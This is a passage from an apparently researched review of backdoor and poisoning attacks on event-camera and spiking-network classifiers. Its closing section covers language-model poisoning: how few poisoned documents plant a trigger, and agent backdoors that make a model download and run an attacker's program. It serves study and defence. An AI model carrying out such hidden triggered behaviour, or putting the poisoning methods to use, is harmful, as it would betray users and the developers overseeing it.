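The attacks often failed in less favourable settings. On CIFAR10-DVS and the gesture data, the static square generally had to be 10% of the image size, because the network could not learn a square of 1%. Poisoning rates ranged from 0.1% to 10% of the number of clean recordings. The paper attributes some failures on the gesture data to having only one poisoned recording at the 1% rate, but 1% of the 1,176 recordings is about 12, and one recording corresponds to a rate of 0.1%.

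The square's position also mattered. A square with no events in it is black, like the background, so in an empty corner of a digit recording it changed nothing and the attack failed. In the middle, it covered part of the digit, much as an object blocks part of the view, and the attack's success rate reached 100%. Over busy parts of the picture, the moving square had an advantage because it did not hide the same area in every frame.

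The "smart" trigger is meant to choose its position and polarity automatically. The attacker divides the picture into nine parts, counts the changes in each part across the training data, and places a moving square in one of them. The best choice was the most active part and the polarity that was rarest there, which made the square stand out. Abad and colleagues attribute the method's failure on the gesture data to the small number of recordings available for counting.

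For the "dynamic" trigger, a second network $g$ generates a different faint pattern for every recording and every frame. The attacker trains it together with the victim's network $f$, whose weights are $\theta$, by minimising:

$$\sum_{i}\;\alpha\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)+(1-\alpha)\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+g(x_i)),\,y_t\big)\quad\text{with}\quad \|g(x_i)\|_\infty\leq\gamma$$

The first term is small when the model classifies clean recordings correctly, and the second is small when the model outputs the target label $y_t$ for recordings that contain the pattern. The attacker balances the two terms with $\alpha$, and $\gamma$ limits how much any pixel can change. Training also adjusts $g$ to make the second term small, so the pattern and the backdoor develop together. The attack succeeded 100% of the time on N-MNIST in every setting and, except when $\alpha$ was 0.9, at least 95% on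 the gestures. It did worse on CIFAR10-DVS when the pattern was very faint.

Twenty-five people then looked at sets of four gesture images and tried to pick out the one with a trigger. On average, 50.6% of them found the static square, 73.3% the moving square and 84% the smart trigger. The smart trigger, which is placed automatically, was the easiest of the three to notice, perhaps because the placement method favours contrast. Only 4% found the dynamic trigger when $\gamma$ was 0.01, while 96% found it when $\gamma$ was 0.1. Four per cent is one person, and random guessing would have given about six correct answers, so the result supports the claim that people cannot see the faint pattern, although the study was small and used still images.

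A more serious limitation of the faint pattern is that no camera can report one hundredth of an event. A change of 0.01 can exist only in the array fed to the network, so the attacker would have to alter that array while the system is running. Abad and colleagues say they consider only triggers in digital samples, not triggers applied in the world. They also found that defences borrowed from ordinary networks were often unreliable here, a problem that *Unsupervised Backdoor Detection and Mitigation for Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) later addressed.

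### Splitting a trigger between participants

In federated learning, many devices train copies of a model on their own data and send the resulting weights to a server, which averages them into a shared model without receiving the data. An attacker who controls a few devices can poison the data on them, but averaging in the weights from the other devices weakens the effect.

Event recordings extend over time, so several malicious devices can each add a different part of the trigger. Abad, Picek and Urbieta (2024) call their version of this attack Time Bandits in *Time-Distributed Backdoor Attacks on Federated Spiking Learning*. With two malicious devices and 16 frames, one device puts a square in the first eight frames of its poisoned recordings and the other puts it in the last eight, so inspecting a single device's data would not reveal the whole trigger. During the attack, the square appears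 in all 16 frames.

On N-MNIST, this attack reached 100% success in eight of nine set-ups, with 10 to 50 devices. On the gesture data, its success rate never exceeded 32.3% with two malicious devices, but eight malicious devices out of 50 raised it to as much as 84.4%. The gesture models were poor to begin with, because dividing 1,176 recordings among 50 devices leaves each with about 24. Clean accuracy was at most 50.4% in those set-ups, compared with 91.7% when one device trained on all the recordings. When attacks failed on the two ten-class datasets, success rates were often close to 10%, which suggests that the count included recordings already in the target class.

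Fu and colleagues independently developed a similar attack, Spikewhisper. Three malicious devices each poison six of 18 frames, and the trigger is a square whose polarity differs between the three periods. The complete trigger reached 99% success on N-MNIST by the 42nd round of training, while each part alone succeeded less than 2% of the time. On CIFAR10-DVS, the static version passed 99% by the 120th round. The attack failed when the trigger filled only a third of the frames in each period or when the square was in the middle of the picture.

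Both studies favoured the attacker in some respects. Fu and colleagues used only ten participants and included all three malicious devices in every training round, whereas a real server would usually choose devices at random. They report that splitting the trigger worked far better than having every malicious device poison all 18 frames. They kept the total number of altered pixels the same to make the comparison fair, but a device that alters three times as many frames must then alter fewer recordings or smaller areas, and their own tests show that small squares work badly. This could explain part of the difference.

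### Why Event Trojan changes the stream

The spiking-network studies put their triggers into frames that software had already made from the events. In *Event Trojan*, a paper from the ECCV computer-vision conference, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2024) argue that an attacker could rarely do this. The step that converts events into an array is usually built into the model, and the attacker may not know which conversion it uses. Remaking the array from the original recording also removes any trigger added to the old one.

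Event Trojan therefore adds events to the stream itself. Let $\mathcal{E}$ be the stream of events, $R$ the conversion to an array, and $f$ the classifier. A conventional image trigger $T$ changes the converted array, so the model receives $f(T(R(\mathcal{E})))$. In Event Trojan, the model receives $f(R(T(\mathcal{E})))$, and the extra events go through the same conversion as the genuine ones. Oyama and colleagues faced the equivalent problem with an ordinary camera when they disturbed its wiring and had to allow for later processing.

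Their first trigger is a fixed set of 100 ON events in a ten-by-ten block of pixels, at the same place and time in every poisoned recording. Wang and colleagues tested it with five conversions on one network, ResNet-18. The trigger survived conversion, with a success rate of 86.4% with time surfaces, 88.3% with event frames, and between 94.6% and 99.8% with the other three.

Altering only the times or only the polarities gave success rates below 10%. This was a quick test of simple changes, so it does not rule out timing as a trigger. Two later papers, *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) and *T-Backdoor* (2026), concern timing-based attacks.

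### A trigger with learned times

The second trigger keeps the 100 positions but gives the events different times in each recording. A small network takes 100 times sampled from the genuine events, $\mathbf{t}$, and produces 100 new ones, $\mathbf{s}$. Its loss, with weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, is:

$$\lambda_1\,\frac{\mathbf{s}\cdot\mathbf{t}}{\|\mathbf{s}\|\,\|\mathbf{t}\|}+\lambda_2\,\psi(\mathbf{s},\mathbf{t})$$

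The fraction is the cosine similarity between the new times and the sampled ones. Making it small makes the two lists less alike, which should help the classifier detect the trigger. The function $\psi$ adds the squared differences between the lists' means and between their variances. Making $\psi$ small keeps the new times within the usual range for the recording.

The two terms look contradictory, but a short calculation shows that they can both be low. If the lists have the same mean $\mu$ and the same variance $\sigma^2$, the cosine becomes:

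$$\frac{\mu^2+\operatorname{cov}}{\mu^2+\sigma^2}$$

Here $\operatorname{cov}$ is the covariance between the lists. Its minimum is $-\sigma^2$, reached when every time is reflected around the mean, so that early times become late and vice versa. For example, sampled times of 2 and 8 milliseconds would become 8 and 2. The new list has the same spread as the old one but differs from it, entry by entry, as much as the matching allows.

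In their tests, removing the cosine term cut attack success on ResNet-18 from 99.7% to 11.9%. Without $\psi$, success was 100% and clean accuracy was 85.7%, compared with 86.2% for the full loss. The case for $\psi$ therefore depends on whether it makes the trigger harder to find, and the evidence for that is mixed. Wang and colleagues describe the learned trigger as less noticeable than the fixed one, but the fixed trigger changed the converted image less by their own measure.

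The method also fits awkwardly with the attacker the paper describes, who can alter some training data but has no control over training. In the published procedure, the small network and the victim's classifier train at the same time, with newly generated triggers in each batch, which an attacker who only supplies data could not arrange. This difficulty may be avoidable. The loss above contains no term for the classifier's output, so as written the small network could learn its times in advance, and the attacker could then release a finished set of poisoned recordings. The paper does not report a test of this.

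### Results on objects and cars

Wang and colleagues tested both triggers on N-Caltech101 and N-Cars at a poisoning rate of 10%. N-Caltech101 contains recordings of still pictures, made with an event camera on a moving motorised mount because a motionless camera would have recorded almost nothing. The recordings in N-Cars come from a camera mounted on a car, and the task is only to decide whether a car is present. The table gives clean accuracy and then attack success, in per cent, for four of the networks.

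| Network | N-Caltech101, fixed | N-Caltech101, learned times | N-Cars, fixed | N-Cars, learned times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 85.6 / 96.7 | 86.2 / 99.7 | 92.2 / 99.7 | 92.7 / 100 |
| VGG-16 | 70.6 / 18.1 | 85.3 / 97.7 | 92.1 / 99.7 | 92.9 / 100 |
| Swin-S | 74.9 / 21.6 | 89.0 / 99.9 | 79.7 / 50.9 | 94.8 / 100 |
| ViT-S | 50.9 / 14.7 | 47.3 / 87.7 | 84.5 / 97.3 | 87.2 / 100 |

The supplement to *Event Trojan* (2024) reports results for 22 networks. On N-Caltech101, the fixed trigger succeeded less than a third of the time on 11 of them, while the learned trigger succeeded more than 94% of the time on 20. The learned trigger's lowest success rate on that dataset was 68.9%, on Inception-v3. On N-Cars, it succeeded at least 97% of the time on every network.

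On VGG-16, clean accuracy was also about 15 points lower with the fixed trigger than with the learned one. Wang and colleagues attribute this to background noise and the uneven class sizes in N-Caltech101. If the network could not detect the trigger, the poisoned recordings may also have acted as ordinary recordings with wrong labels and made it learn less well. Something similar may have happened with the earrings in the face-recognition study. The results tables give no accuracy for networks trained on clean data, so it is hard to judge how much either trigger reduced accuracy.

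N-Cars has only two classes, which makes a high attack success rate easier to reach. With the fixed trigger, VGG-19 had a 100% attack success rate but only 48.9% clean accuracy. A network that gave every recording the target label would score about the same if the classes were roughly equal in size, so this looks like a broken model rather than a successful backdoor. With the learned trigger, clean accuracy stayed above 87% on all 22 networks, so the same objection does not apply.

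### What a real scene would have to produce

Event Trojan comes closer to a physical attack than the earlier studies because its trigger consists of whole events and passes through the model's normal conversion. The trigger is still digital, since the attacker inserts the events into a recording or into data on its way to the model and changes nothing in front of the camera.

Several of these triggers would also be difficult to create with real light. A pixel could produce ON events in all 16 frames and no OFF events, as in some versions of the static square, only if the light reaching it kept getting brighter. With a threshold of 0.2, sixteen ON events in a row require the light to become about 25 times brighter over the recording. A real square moving across the view would also differ from the moving trigger. If it were plain and brighter than its background, it would produce ON events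 along its front edge, OFF events along its back edge and very few in between.

The fixed trigger in Event Trojan, a burst of ON events in a ten-by-ten block, looks more like something a lamp could produce. But a real lamp also produces OFF events when it turns off, and its light may reach more of the scene. Riaño, Abad and colleagues tested flashes in front of a real event camera later in 2024.

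## Flashing lights and timing as event-camera triggers, 2024 to 2026

The triggers in the earlier event-camera attacks, squares and noise, existed only in data. In November 2024, Riaño and colleagues tried to produce a trigger with real light in front of an event camera, which they believed was a first for a backdoor attack on a spiking network. They concluded that a steady mark would not work, so they used a flashing light and called the attack Flashy Backdoor.

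### Why a fixed mark disappears

An event camera records only changes in brightness. If an attacker switches on a small lamp in the corner of its view and leaves it on, the lamp will appear in only the first frame or two of a recording. By contrast, the static square in the earlier software attacks appeared in all 16 frames.

Riaño and colleagues consider it impractical to keep making the lamp brighter, partly because the extra light would also cause unwanted events in the surroundings. Switching the lamp off and on again is easier. When the light goes off, the pixels output OFF events and store the darker level, so they can detect the next flash as a change. The paper describes this as giving each pixel time to reset its threshold. In the usual model of an event camera, the stored light level changes and the threshold is fixed, but the effect is the same.

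### From a square to a flash that fills the view

The attacker in this study does not know the network's design or weights, but can add poisoned recordings to a public dataset or alter the data while an outside firm trains the network. Riaño and colleagues developed the trigger in software in three steps. They used one poisoned recording for every ten clean ones.

The first version, the framed backdoor, puts a block in one corner of the picture for only some of the 16 frames. Larger blocks needed fewer frames. On the gesture recordings, a block with a size of 30% reached 100% success when it lasted seven frames, while one that filled the picture needed three. Small blocks gave erratic results. At a size of 10%, the success rate averaged over three training runs was 12% with five frames, 63% with six, 16% with seven and 59% with eight. With six frames, the standard deviation was 41 percentage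 points, so the network probably learned the backdoor in some runs but not in others.

The second version, the strobing backdoor, leaves clean frames between the triggered ones. Frame $t$ contains the trigger if:

$$i\leq t<i+d\quad\text{and}\quad (t-i)\bmod(g+1)=0$$

Here $i$ is the first triggered frame, $d$ is the total duration in frames, and $g$ is the number of clean frames in each gap. For example, if a recording has frames numbered 0 to 15, with $i=0$, $d=5$ and $g=1$, the first condition allows frames 0 to 4. The second keeps only those divisible by 2, so the trigger appears in frames 0, 2 and 4. With $g=0$, it would appear in all five frames, as in the framed version.

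The results for small strobing blocks are hard to interpret. A block with a size of 20%, shown in three frames at the start with one clean frame between each, has a success rate of 12% in one of the paper's tables and 99% in another. The second table does not state the trigger's polarity, which may explain the difference.

The third version, Flashy Backdoor, fills the whole picture and always leaves at least one clean frame between flashes. It imitates a flashing torch pointed at the camera, so the attacker doesn't have to project a sharp-edged block onto one part of the sensor. In software, two flashes at the start of a gesture recording were enough for 100% success. In other tests, three flashes succeeded over 99.9% of the time on N-MNIST, 95.5% on CIFAR10-DVS and 90.3% on the gestures. Clean accuracy on CIFAR10-DVS was 64.5%, three percentage points lower than with a smaller static block.

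### Why late flashes did worse

Triggers near the end of a recording worked badly. Riaño and colleagues suggest that this is because spiking units accumulate charge over time, so a late trigger leaves them less time to reach the threshold. They add that this explanation needs more testing.

Their own results allow a partial check. The table lists the full-frame triggers they placed at the end of gesture recordings. The timing of the first flash assumes that each trigger finished on the last frame.

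| Triggered frames | Clean frames in each gap | First triggered frame | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 7 | 100 |
| 8 | 0 | 8 | 86.0 |
| 4 | 1 | 9 | 50.9 |
| 6 | 0 | 10 | 24.7 |
| 1 | 0 | 15 | 11.1 |

The success rate falls steadily as the first flash comes later, whatever the number of flashes. Four flashes that began at frame 9 did better than six that began at frame 10. This supports the idea that the remaining time matters.

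Accumulated charge may not be the only reason. Spiking networks usually average their output over all time steps. If this one did, a flash starting at frame 10 would leave ten frames of output favouring the real gesture and at most six favouring the attacker's label. A flash starting at frame 7 would leave seven frames for the real gesture and up to nine for the attacker's label. This count is crude because the output can be stronger in some frames than in others, but it roughly matches the point where the attack starts to work.

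The table also suggests that strobing may have helped late triggers by making the first flash earlier, since gaps spread the flashes out. The paper attributes the improvement to the gaps themselves. In a separate test with smaller blocks, lengthening the gaps from one frame to four raised the success of late triggers from 18% to 80%. Under the same assumption, the longer gaps also moved the first flash from frame 11 to frame 5.

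An earlier flash was not always better. A single full-frame flash succeeded 47% of the time when it came in the middle of the recording but only 19% at the start, which neither explanation accounts for.

### A torch and a laser pointer in front of a real camera

For the physical test, four people made the gestures from the original dataset. The researchers' camera was newer and had a much higher resolution than the original, so they adjusted its sensitivity and then cropped and shrank the recordings to match. They made 89 clean recordings and 78 in which they flashed a household torch or a red laser pointer at the camera. They had trained the backdoored models only on the original dataset and simulated flashes.

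A model without a backdoor classified 76.4% of the clean recordings correctly and gave the target label to seven of the 78 triggered ones (9.0%). The next table gives the results for the backdoored models, which differed in the polarity and length of the simulated flashes. Each pair of numbers gives the attack success rate, then clean accuracy, in per cent.

| Events in the simulated flashes | Length 1 | Length 3 | Length 5 |
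|---|---|---|---|
| One polarity only | 38.5 / 73.0 | 45.7 / 72.7 | 43.6 / 70.0 |
| The other polarity only | 65.4 / 53.2 | 60.7 / 60.3 | 66.2 / 50.2 |
| Both polarities | 32.0 / 67.8 | 97.9 / 71.5 | 90.2 / 70.0 |

The best setting had an attack success rate of 97.9% and a clean accuracy of 71.5%, about five points below the clean model's. The average success rate and its standard deviation match three training runs in which two models gave the target label to all 78 triggered recordings and the third gave it to 73. The clean model gave that label to only seven of the 78, so the light alone did not cause this result.

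Flashes with both polarities probably worked best because they most resembled real flashes. In most of the triggered recordings, the flash frames contained both ON and OFF events. If the 16 frames divide a six-second recording equally, each covers about 0.4 seconds, long enough for a light to come on and go off within one frame. Models trained on single-polarity flashes had to recognise a pattern that differed from their training data, and their success rates never exceeded 66.2%.

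Success rates for the other settings also varied widely between training runs. The standard deviation was between 23 and 36 points for the three models in the top row, and 30 points for the shortest flash with both polarities. An attacker who trained one model and used the wrong simulated flash could easily get a backdoor that hardly worked. Riaño and colleagues compared the nine settings on the same 78 recordings they used for the reported results, so the best figure is somewhat favourable, as in the laser study on traffic signs. The attack did not depend on a single setting, since longer flashes with both polarities reached 90.2%.

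The test is good evidence that a backdoor learned from simulated flashes can respond to real light, because the attack worked despite the simple simulation, a different camera and people who were not in the training data. But the test used only 78 recordings of four people, and the paper does not report separate success rates for the torch and the laser pointer or for each person.

The light also made the gestures harder to classify. The clean model's accuracy was 76.4% on the clean recordings and 61.5% on the triggered ones, where it misclassified 30 of 78. These were separate recordings, so some of the 15-point difference may be chance. An attacker who wanted any wrong answer, rather than a specific one, would get some by shining a light at the camera without poisoning anything.

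### From a gesture to a road

Riaño and colleagues cite autonomous driving as one reason to study these attacks, but they did not test a driving task. Their camera recorded a person making gestures, which produces a fairly simple set of events. A camera on a moving car records edges moving across the whole view, and these background events could make a flash less distinctive.

The torch was 20 centimetres from the sensor. At greater distances, the beam spread out and no longer produced the trigger properly. In a simplified example, if the torch makes the light at a pixel five times as bright from 20 centimetres away, and its light weakens with the square of the distance, the added light from 2 metres would be a hundredth as strong. The pixel would become only 4% brighter, and a camera that needs a 20% change would record nothing. Bright daylight would shorten the range further.

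The researchers flashed the laser pointer from different positions and distances and saw no difference in the recorded trigger, but they don't give the distances. A camera lens is a much smaller target than a traffic sign, and they did not try to hit a lens on a moving vehicle.

Timing would also be harder to control. The best models were trained on flashes at the start of a recording. A car's system has to divide a continuous stream into short sections, and a roadside attacker would not know when each section begins. Flashes late in a section could fail, as they did in the software tests.

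Ordinary roads also have many flashing lights, including indicators, emergency vehicles and faulty street lamps. A full-frame flash is more extreme than most of these, but the study did not measure accidental activation. Riaño and colleagues leave tests under changing light, background activity and bad weather to future work. *BadSNN* (Miah, Vu and Bi, 2026) states that such triggers remain effective under varying lighting and motion and cites *Flashy Backdoor* in that discussion, but *Flashy Backdoor* reports no tests that varied either.

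### Changing only the order and speed of frames

A flash adds events to a recording, and someone who counts the events in each frame might notice it. *T-Backdoor*, from September 2026, describes triggers that only repeat, drop or rearrange the frames a recording already contains. If $\mathbf{x}^{(t)}$ is frame $t$ of the original recording, the triggered recording is:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}^{(t)}=\mathbf{x}^{(\sigma(t))}$$

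The function $\sigma$ selects which original frame appears at each position. The attack has three versions. The rate trigger speeds the recording up or slows it down, the latency trigger delays it, and the jitter trigger swaps pairs of frames. The table shows how the paper's formulas change a ten-frame recording, the length used in most of the experiments.

| Trigger | Original frames in their new order |
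|---|---|
| None | 0 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 9 |
| Rate, half speed | 0 0 1 1 2 2 3 3 4 4 |
| Rate, 1.8 times speed | 0 1 3 5 7 9 9 9 9 9 |
| Latency, one frame | 0 0 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 |
| Jitter, one swap | 5 1 2 3 4 0 6 7 8 9 |

The researchers, who also wrote *BadSNN*, trained spiking networks on N-MNIST, CIFAR10-DVS and N-Caltech101, with 10% of the training recordings poisoned. The attack had a success rate near 100% in almost every setting. The lowest rates in the main tests, 96.0% to 97.6%, came from a speed of 1.2, which changes a recording only slightly. Clean accuracy usually fell by no more than about three points, though five swaps reduced it by about nine points on N-Caltech101.

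These rates are far higher than in *Event Trojan*, where timing changes alone stayed below 10%, but the later study used spiking networks and moved whole frames.

The three triggers differed more when less data was poisoned. With 1% of the CIFAR10-DVS training set poisoned, the rate trigger succeeded 100% of the time, the latency trigger 75.7% and the jitter trigger 52.2%. At 5%, all three reached at least 98.7%. But the rate trigger in this test ran at one tenth of normal speed. With a ten-frame recording, the formula then selects frame 0 all ten times, which produces a still image. A network can easily learn to recognise a frozen recording, and a person could easily find one by comparing neighbouring frames.

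The choice of datasets probably helped too. All three come from still pictures, and a machine or software produced the movement in a set pattern. Clean recordings therefore have similar timing, which makes a delay or a swap stand out. *T-Backdoor* reports no results for the gesture dataset, in which people start at different moments and move at different speeds. A network trained on those recordings might confuse a short delay with a person who started late.

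The latency trigger also worked with five target labels, each assigned a different delay, and its average success rate stayed above 99% on all three datasets. Restricting the attack to certain inputs was harder. When the researchers tried to limit the trigger to three classes of CIFAR10-DVS, it succeeded on 79 to 84% of recordings from those classes, but 27 to 41% of triggered recordings from other classes also received the target label.

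Nobody seems to have produced these triggers physically. *T-Backdoor* describes a digital attack, and its formulas would be difficult or impossible to reproduce in front of a camera. The jitter trigger swaps the order of events, which cannot happen in a real scene, so an attacker needs access to the recording or the software that processes it. The latency trigger repeats the first frame exactly. A real scene would rarely do this, but a fault or malicious code in the processing could delay the data.

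The rate trigger comes closest to something an attacker could do, because a person or vehicle can move more slowly, but real slow movement produces different data. When an edge crosses a pixel at half speed, the brightness changes by the same amount over twice the time, so each frame contains roughly half as many events. The half-speed trigger instead repeats each original frame with all its events. A backdoor trained on repeated frames might therefore not respond to real slow movement. If it did, ordinary differences in speed could activate it by accident.

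### Changing the neurons' settings

*BadSNN*, from February 2026, describes a backdoor that needs no triggered examples or false labels in the training data. It uses two settings of the spiking units: the firing threshold and the time constant, which controls how quickly charge leaks away. The attacker must control the whole training process.

During training, the attacker selects a small set $P$ of genuine examples from the target class and trains the network on them twice, once with normal settings $S_n$ and once with altered settings $S_m$:

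$$\min\;\sum_{x\notin P}\ell\big(F(x;S_n),y\big)+\sum_{x\in P}\Big[\ell\big(F(x;S_n),y\big)+\ell\big(F(x;S_m),y\big)\Big]$$

The first sum and the first term in the brackets train the network on its normal task. The last term trains it to give the target label when the units behave abnormally. In the main tests, the normal threshold was 1.0 and the altered one was 1.5. Training uses the altered settings only with examples of the target class, so the network can learn to associate unusual pulse activity with that class.

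After training, the attacker looks for a change to the input that produces similarly unusual activity. For event data, Miah and colleagues add a random number between −0.03 and 0.03 to every pixel in every frame, then limit the values to between 0 and 1. They intend this to make the network send more pulses than usual. A higher threshold would normally make units send fewer, so the trigger does not simply reproduce the effect of the altered settings, but they treat both effects as activity outside the normal range.

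The attacker releases the model with a threshold between the normal and altered values, because the trigger is weak at the normal threshold and the altered one reduces accuracy on clean inputs. On N-MNIST, a threshold of 1.10 gave 94.1% clean accuracy and 100% attack success, compared with 96.1% accuracy for a clean model.

The conflict between clean accuracy and attack success is clearer with ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, the version with an optimised trigger had 87.2% clean accuracy and 82.7% attack success at a threshold of 1.10. At 1.20, attack success rose to almost 100%, but clean accuracy fell to 11.9%. That is barely more accurate than giving every picture the target label, which would be right 10% of the time because CIFAR-10 has ten classes of equal size. On German traffic signs, a threshold of 1.10 gave 92.6% accuracy and 75.6% attack success. The researchers altered existing photographs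 in software for these tests.

The *BadSNN* attack succeeded 100% of the time on N-MNIST, a set of event-camera recordings of handwritten digits and the only event dataset in the paper. It did much worse on harder datasets. When the same researchers compared it with their newer attack in *T-Backdoor*, *BadSNN* succeeded 8.4% of the time on CIFAR10-DVS and 0.4% on N-Caltech101.

No one has tested this attack physically either. Its trigger for event data, like the faint noise that Abad and colleagues generated, adds fractions of an event, which no camera can output. A flickering light might raise the network's activity enough to set off the backdoor, but the paper does not test one. The owner could also weaken the attack by returning the threshold to its normal value.

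### Later event-camera attacks

More recent work uses driving data, but not a physical backdoor trigger. *Emerging Threats and Countermeasures in Neuromorphic Systems* (2026), a survey, notes that attackers can make spiking networks less efficient instead of changing their answers. In *Event Burst Trigger*, Baek, Lee and Lee (2026) did this to SpikeYOLO, a spiking object detector, using city driving recordings from the Prophesee GEN1 dataset.

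The attacker only supplies data. The poisoned recordings contain extra events, either near real objects or across the whole picture, and many overlapping false boxes alongside the correct ones. The detector learns to propose many boxes when it receives the extra events, and later software has to remove the duplicates.

That software may have to compare every box with every other one, which takes $N(N-1)/2$ comparisons for $N$ boxes. Going from 100 boxes to 600 raises the number of comparisons from 4,950 to 179,700, about 36 times as many. Baek and colleagues measured a slowdown of up to 38 times in this step, though not in the whole detector. The result resembles that of the Sponge attack on ordinary detectors, but Sponge required control of training.

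They say that detection accuracy changed little, falling by less than 0.099 on a scale from 0 to 1. A drop close to that limit would be almost ten percentage points, which a careful developer might notice. They inserted the events into existing recordings, so the experiment does not show whether a light or object in front of a car could produce them.

No later physical test of a backdoor with an event camera seems to have appeared by early October 2026. *T-Backdoor* reviews earlier attacks on spiking networks and names only Flashy Backdoor as physical.

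In *Adversarial Attacks on Event-Based Pedestrian Detectors*, Lin, Niu and colleagues (2025) describe a physical attack that doesn't use a backdoor. They designed clothes with black and white blocks to hide the wearer from an event-based detector trained on GEN1. They simulated a person in motion, converted the video into events and adjusted the pattern until the detector's confidence fell. In one set of simulated tests, the detector missed the person in 63.1% of sequences with the best pattern, compared with 1.2% for plain white clothes and 4.7% for a random pattern. They then produced real clothes, which they report also made detection much worse.

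The clothes avoid the problem of the fixed mark without flashing, because the edges between their black and white blocks keep producing events as the wearer walks, just as a sticker's edges do when the camera moves. On a road, a moving pattern like this might be a more practical backdoor trigger than a torch held close to the lens. Lin and colleagues did not poison any training data, so their results do not show whether a detector could learn such a trigger.

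## Physical triggers compared with text triggers, 2024 to 2026

Language models can have backdoors too, and their triggers are usually text. A text trigger doesn't pass through weather, a lens or a shutter before reaching the model, so the attacker faces different problems from someone who aims a laser at a sign. Some newer models for cars and robots take both images and written instructions, so researchers can test both kinds of trigger on the same model.

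### What a text trigger is

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. The simplest text trigger is a fixed sequence of tokens, such as an odd phrase or a string of rare symbols. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, list subtler triggers from earlier research, including grammatical patterns, writing styles and punctuation. A trigger can also be a condition that the text states or implies, for example that it discusses events from after the model's release.

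### How much poisoned text a backdoor needs

Developers first train a language model on a huge amount of text, much of it from the public web, in a stage called pretraining. They then train it further on smaller, selected datasets to make it helpful and safe. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) tested whether backdoors from the first stage survive the second. The researchers poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data. One backdoor that survived made the model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared. Without the trigger, the model behaved like an unpoisoned one. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated part of the study and found that this backdoor survived even at a poisoning rate of 0.001%. Backdoors meant to make the model answer harmful requests mostly did not survive.

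For a large model, 0.1% is a lot of text. The largest model that Souly and colleagues trained used 260 billion tokens, and 0.1% of that is 260 million. They tested whether an attacker really needs a fixed share of the data or only a fixed number of documents. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights), giving larger models proportionally more clean text, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The trigger was again meant to produce gibberish, which they measured with perplexity:

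$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(w_t\mid w_{<t})\Big)$$

Here $w_t$ is the $t$-th of $T$ tokens, and $P$ is the probability a language model assigns it given the earlier ones. Perplexity is low for predictable text and high for gibberish. A perplexity of 200 means the model's average uncertainty per token equals that of a choice among 200 equally likely tokens.

With 250 documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, above the increase of 50 that Souly and colleagues counted as a success. The attack failed with 100 documents. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

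They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later training on smaller datasets. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack succeeded, even when they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports a threshold of about 50 poisoned examples for fine-tuning sets of 1,000 to 10,000.

Gibberish is an easy output to teach, however, and the pretraining backdoors in the study by Souly and colleagues did not survive later training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to teach a harder and more dangerous behavior. They trained models to work as agents, which carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. The trigger was meant to make the agent download and run the attacker's program.

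The backdoor remained after full post-training on clean data, but its success rate depended heavily on the trigger. With 0.1% of a 100-billion-token dataset poisoned, the largest model ran the malicious command for 92.7% of requests containing a certain kind of file path, but only 10.5% of those containing a string of rare symbols. A request counted as a success if the model ran the command in at least one of 32 attempts, so a success rate of only about 8% per attempt could produce the 92.7% figure.

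When Hu and colleagues cut the poison to 2,500 documents, the rare string worked for only 1.4% of requests, in a single training run. The total amount of poisoned text was similar to that in the experiment where 250 documents were enough. The 2,500 documents averaged about 200 tokens, or 500,000 in total, and the 250 averaged 1,680, or 420,000 in total. The weaker result therefore probably comes from the harder task and the later training. It also shows that 250 documents are not enough for every backdoor.

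### Why document counts do not carry over to images

Poisoning rates are a poor measure of whether images are harder to poison than text, because they are shares of very different datasets. The study of face recognition with worn objects used rates of 15 to 25%, far higher than those for text, but in a small photograph collection that can be fewer than 200 pictures. Even a tiny share of a language model's training text can be hundreds of thousands of tokens.

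The training procedures differ too. Hu and colleagues used each document once in pretraining, but image models usually go through their training set many times, so one poisoned photograph can affect the weights repeatedly. The face-recognition study also started from networks that already recognised faces and retrained only the final layers, whereas Souly and colleagues trained their main models from scratch.

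Most image studies vary the poisoning rate within one dataset, so the number and the share of poisoned pictures rise together and their effects can't be separated. Souly and colleagues separated them by keeping the number fixed while changing the amount of clean data. Some image results suggest that the number matters. In the 2017 glasses experiment, 57 poisoned pictures in a collection of about 600,000 were enough to plant a backdoor.

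The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs may also depend on how much the trigger varies. A repeated phrase gives a language model the same tokens each time, but a physical object looks different from different positions, so fifty photographs of a balloon from one position may not prepare a model for a balloon seen from another. Even for text, *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that a model's sensitivity to poisoning changes with its size and with how far training has progressed.

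### One phrase, many laser spots

Suppose a tokenizer converts a three-word trigger into the tokens 4102, 877 and 15930. Anyone who copies the phrase exactly produces the same three tokens, regardless of the country, the time of day or the surrounding text.

A laser spot on a traffic sign has no such fixed form. Its width in the picture, in pixels, is roughly:

$$w=\frac{fW}{Z}\cos\phi$$

Here $W$ is the real width of the spot, $Z$ is its distance from the camera, $\phi$ is the angle from which the camera sees the sign, and $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels. The table shows the result for a round spot 5 centimetres wide and a focal length of 2,000 pixels.

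| Distance | Angle | Width and height in pixels | Pixels covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | Straight on | 20 × 20 | 314 |
| 5 m | 60° to the side | 10 × 20 | 157 |
| 15 m | Straight on | 6.7 × 6.7 | 35 |
| 30 m | Straight on | 3.3 × 3.3 | 9 |
| 30 m | 60° to the side | 1.7 × 3.3 | 4 |

Daylight, exposure and noise also change a physical trigger's colours, so the attacker has to train the model on a range of related patterns, as LaserGuider did with its varied drawings.

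A text backdoor can be much more selective than a physical one. Souly and colleagues tested phrases that looked similar to the trigger. In the fine-tuning experiments, the models almost never responded to them. In one pretraining test, concentrated poisoning made the model respond to some similar phrases, but further training on clean text largely corrected this.

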